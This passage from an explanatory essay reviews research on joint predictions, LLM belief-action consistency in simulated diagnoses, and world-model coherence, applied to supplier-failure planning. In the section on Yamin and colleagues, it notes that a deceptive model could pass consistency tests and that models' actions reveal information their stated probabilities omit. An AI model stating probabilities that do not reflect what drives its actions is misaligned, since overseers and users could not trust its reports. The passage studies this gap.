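| Fair coin | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Unknown coin | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |

Suppose a player has ten flips and wins $1 for each head. The best plan is to flip the unknown coin first, keep using it if it lands heads, and otherwise switch to the fair coin. This wins $7.25 on average, compared with $5 from flipping only the fair coin. A player who knows only the marginal probabilities has no reason to start with the unknown coin, because they don't know that its first flip determines all the later ones. Similarly, if a factory is choosing between two new suppliers, one known to deliver late half the time and the other either always late or never late, a trial order is worth placing only with the second.

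More options make the problem worse. In an example from *Approximate Thompson Sampling via Epistemic Neural Networks* (2023), all the options but one are known to pay out half the time, and the remaining one either always pays or never does. A player with only marginal probabilities has to find that option by luck, so the average loss grows in proportion to the number of options. With joint predictions for two tries, the player can identify it immediately.

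In the Neural Testbed (2021), Osband and colleagues looked for this effect in trained networks. They generated random problems in which a network had to classify points on a plane into two groups. They then compared seven training methods by how far the predictions were from the true probabilities, both for single points and for ten points together. The errors below are Kullback-Leibler divergences, so lower is better.

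| Method | Error on single points | Error on ten points together |
|---|---|---|
| One ordinary network | 0.129 | 1.367 |
| Ensemble of ordinary networks | 0.128 | 1.356 |
| Ensemble with random prior functions | 0.129 | 1.015 |
| Langevin sampling | 0.122 | 0.947 |

A forecaster who multiplied the single predictions would have an error of roughly 1.3 on ten points, about ten times the error on one. Four of the seven methods, including the ordinary ensemble, did no better. Adding random prior functions, which give each network in the ensemble a different fixed starting point, barely changed the single predictions but made the joint ones much better, mainly when training data was scarce.

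Osband and colleagues then had six of the methods choose repeatedly among 1,000 options with unknown payoffs, over 50,000 rounds. They left out Langevin sampling because it was too slow. In each round, a method drew one plausible set of payoffs from its probability distribution and chose the option with the highest payoff in that set. Methods with better joint predictions in the first test lost much less by choosing poor options. Accuracy on single points did not correlate significantly with these losses.

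Six methods are a small sample, and all six chose options using a procedure that depends directly on joint predictions. But the pattern held when Osband and colleagues changed the type and size of network that generated the problems. *Approximate Thompson Sampling via Epistemic Neural Networks* also found that methods with better joint predictions made better decisions in standard reinforcement learning tasks, in which a program learns from rewards over a series of actions.

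Osband, Wen and colleagues (2021) proved in *Epistemic Neural Networks* that a network can have a small error on single predictions and still lead to decisions no better than random guessing. They also proved that a sufficiently small error on joint predictions always leads to nearly optimal decisions, provided the reward depends only on the action and the outcomes being predicted.

The Testbed shows that poor joint predictions can cause poor decisions, but not how much this affects the advice people get from a chatbot. Its networks were tiny and learned from numerical data, whereas language models answer from general knowledge and may not use their stated probabilities when they recommend an action.

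### Do models act on the probabilities they state?

A good forecast that two suppliers will fail together is of little use if the model then recommends a plan that ignores it. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (February 2026) presented a way to test whether a model's decisions fit its stated probabilities. They described a patient and asked the model how likely it was that the patient had a particular condition. In a separate session, they gave the model the same description and asked it to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer the decision.

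The test checks whether any reasonable decision-maker could hold the stated belief and act as the model did. Yamin and colleagues do not assume they know how the model values a correct diagnosis or a missed one. They also allow for some randomness, so the decision-maker only has to favour actions with higher expected value. Such a decision-maker must meet two conditions.

One condition is *sufficiency*, which means that the stated probability should reflect all the information about the patient's condition that the model uses in its decision. Suppose a model gives 200 patients a 30% chance of heart disease and diagnoses it in 100 of them. If 45 of those 100 have the disease and only 15 of the other 100 do, the diagnoses reflect information that the 30% estimate left out.

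The other condition is *monotonicity*. As the stated probability rises, the model should move towards actions that are more valuable when the patient is ill. For any two stated probabilities p and p′, with p lower than p′, this means

Σₐ qₐ(p) dₐ ≤ Σₐ qₐ(p′) dₐ

Here qₐ(p) is how often the model takes action a when it outputs p, and dₐ is how much more valuable that action is if the patient has the condition than if not. A linear program searches for values of dₐ, not all equal, that make the inequality hold. If none exist, no preferences of this kind can explain the model's decisions.

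Yamin and colleagues proved that a model passes both tests if and only if some decision-maker of this kind who held the stated beliefs could have produced the same pattern of answers and actions. Passing does not prove the model reported its beliefs honestly, because a sufficiently sophisticated deceiver could also pass.

The four tasks had 200 cases each. Two used real records of heart disease and diabetes, and two used probability models that a paediatric expert had built for fever and for crying in infants. The table shows the results for each model. The last column gives the average reduction in squared error when a statistical model predicts the patient's true condition from both the stated probability and the action, instead of from the probability alone.

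| Model | Tasks that failed sufficiency | Tasks that failed monotonicity | Information added by the action |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 4.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 5.1% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 6.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 4 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 15.2% |

All 16 combinations of model and task failed sufficiency, but the failures were mostly small. Knowing the action clearly improved the prediction in only eight. The largest improvement was about 30%, for Llama on diabetes. Recalibrating the stated probabilities did not remove the failures. On monotonicity, nine combinations clearly passed, six were too close to the boundary to show a steady shift, and one, Llama on fever, failed.

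Some of the apparent hidden knowledge could come from the model's preferences. The test assumes that the value of a diagnosis depends only on whether the patient is ill. But a model might reasonably be quicker to diagnose older patients because a missed illness would harm them more. If older patients are also ill more often, the model's actions would predict illness better than its stated probabilities do, even if those probabilities were honest. Yamin and colleagues count any such pattern as part of the model's belief, because a tester cannot distinguish preferences from beliefs using answers and actions alone.

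They also checked the law of total probability by asking for the chance of illness with and without a further fact about the patient. The models' answers usually violated this law by much more than those of a statistical model trained on the true probabilities. Models that did well on the decision tests did not necessarily do well here, so a model can act in line with each probability it states even when those probabilities contradict one another.

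The study shows a mismatch between beliefs and actions, but not harm to patients, since all the decisions were simulated. Each task also concerned a single condition, so no model had to give the probability of two illnesses together and then a treatment that depended on both.

### Accurate predictions without a consistent picture

Someone with one consistent picture of how suppliers, ports and factories affect one another could work out any joint probability from it. Scientist AI's designers want their predictor to work this way. A model could instead use a different rule of thumb for each question and still answer most of them well. Its errors would then appear mainly in unusual combinations of events, which backup plans are meant to cover.

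*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) shows why good predictions are weak evidence that a model has a consistent picture of the world. In one example, players drop discs into seven columns that each hold 1,000 discs. Columns are rarely full, so a program that picks them at random makes a legal move more than 99% of the time without using any information about the state of the board.

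Vafa and colleagues trained models on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. Nearly 100% of the models' next turns were legal. Two routes that reach the same intersection and have the same destination should allow exactly the same onward routes, but the models often treated them differently. On a measure of this consistency, where 1 is perfect, a model trained on the shortest routes scored 0.10 and one trained on random routes scored 0.50. When the researchers drew the map implied by the routes from the model trained on random routes, it included streets that could not exist.

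The model trained on shortest routes produced a valid route 99% of the time when there were no detours. When the researchers gave each turn a 1% chance of being replaced by the legal turn to which the model gave the lowest probability, its success rate fell to 66%, and with a 10% chance it fell to 6%. The model trained on random routes did much better and still produced valid routes about half the time when the chance of a detour at each turn was 75%.

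Language models that are now out of date showed a similar pattern. GPT-4 solved every puzzle about seating three people when the clues fixed the whole arrangement. With fewer clues, two different sets of clues can leave the same arrangements possible, and a consistent solver would then accept the same further statements after either set. On a test of this consistency, GPT-4 scored only 0.21, and the best of the eight models scored 0.53.

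Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) dispute what the earlier taxi results show about the inside of a model. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, they examined the internal activity of the model trained on random routes and found an accurate map. For 99.6% of intersections, they could tell from that activity, with at least 90% accuracy, whether the taxi was there. The model's mistakes came mainly from losing track of the taxi's position on long, unusual journeys. Strengthening the internal signal for the correct position removed much of the probability the model gave to illegal turns. In 94 pairs of routes that had failed the consistency test, the model had correctly placed both routes at the same intersection.

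A model that gives contradictory answers may still have a consistent picture but fail to use it reliably. Directions that include an illegal turn are useless to a passenger whatever the cause, but the cause affects the repair. A navigation model without an accurate map needs better training, while one that loses track of its position may only need help tracking it.

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) proposes a way to test whether a model has learned something like a particular theory of the world. The researchers repeatedly train the model on small, artificial data sets that fit the theory, then examine how it extends the pattern to new cases. For example, a model that predicts planetary orbits well might have learned something like Newton's laws. If so, it should tend to extend new data in ways that obey those laws. The same idea could apply to forecasts, since a model that understands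 why two suppliers fail together should also predict what happens when one of them changes ports.

### If nobody bets against a chatbot, does incoherence matter?

People who ask a chatbot for advice are not betting against it, and even a bettor might gain little. A bettor's guaranteed profit against GPT-OSS-120B, the most coherent model that Andrews and Sarkar tested, averaged about $2 for every $1,000 staked.

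The cost of a wrong probability in an ordinary decision also has a limit. Suppose a planner can pay c to avoid a loss of L, and does so when the model's probability q makes the expected loss, qL, greater than c. If the true probability is p, the planner chooses wrongly only when c lies between pL and qL. The average cost of the mistake is therefore at most

L × |p − q|

For a fairly coherent model, misjudging dependence can easily cost more than incoherence. From GPT-OSS-120B's average arbitrage profit, we can conclude only that at least one of its answers was wrong by 0.002 or more. An error of 0.002 costs at most $2,000 on a $1 million risk. Treating the two suppliers as independent underestimates the chance of a stoppage by 4.5 percentage points, which can cost up to $45,000 on the same risk.

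Incoherent probabilities make a model's advice depend on how a question is worded or split up. Suppose a factory would lose $1 million if both its suppliers failed, and could insure against this for $30,000. Asked directly, a model might put the chance of both failing at 2%, which makes the insurance worth $20,000. Asked in two parts, it might give the first failure a 10% chance and the second a 50% chance given the first, which makes the combined chance 5% and the insurance worth $50,000. The factory would refuse the insurance based on the first answer and buy it based on the second, and one of those decisions must be wrong. An insurance seller who knew this could ask the question in two parts to encourage a sale, without betting against the model.

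For decisions about single events, wording seems to matter less as models improve. Smolin and Wilder described the same choice in three ways. They told models to act above a probability threshold such as 33%, said that a missed case was twice as bad as a false alarm, or presented acting as a bet at odds of 2 to 1. All three imply the same threshold for someone who maximises the average result. Weaker models used different thresholds depending on the description, and often required a higher probability before placing a bet. These differences were largely absent in the strongest models, such as GPT-5.6 Terra.

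Choices that depend on several events may be harder, because splitting the question gives a model more chances to contradict itself. Andrews and Sarkar found that irrelevant remarks raised incoherence by up to ten times, which suggests that wording can affect forecasts. But they measured probabilities, not the decisions people or models based on them.

The supplier calculation shows the harm a wrong correlation would do, but not how often planners get one from a model. The experiments found that language models give contradictory answers and that their actions don't always match their beliefs. None of the experiments measured what people lost by following a model's advice about linked events, so the case that such advice does harm rests on sound arithmetic rather than observed losses.

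Such losses would also be hard to notice. Even if the two suppliers have a 5.5% chance of failing together each year, a factory has a 57% chance of going ten years without a stoppage, assuming the years are independent. If it does, the 1% forecast will still look reasonable.
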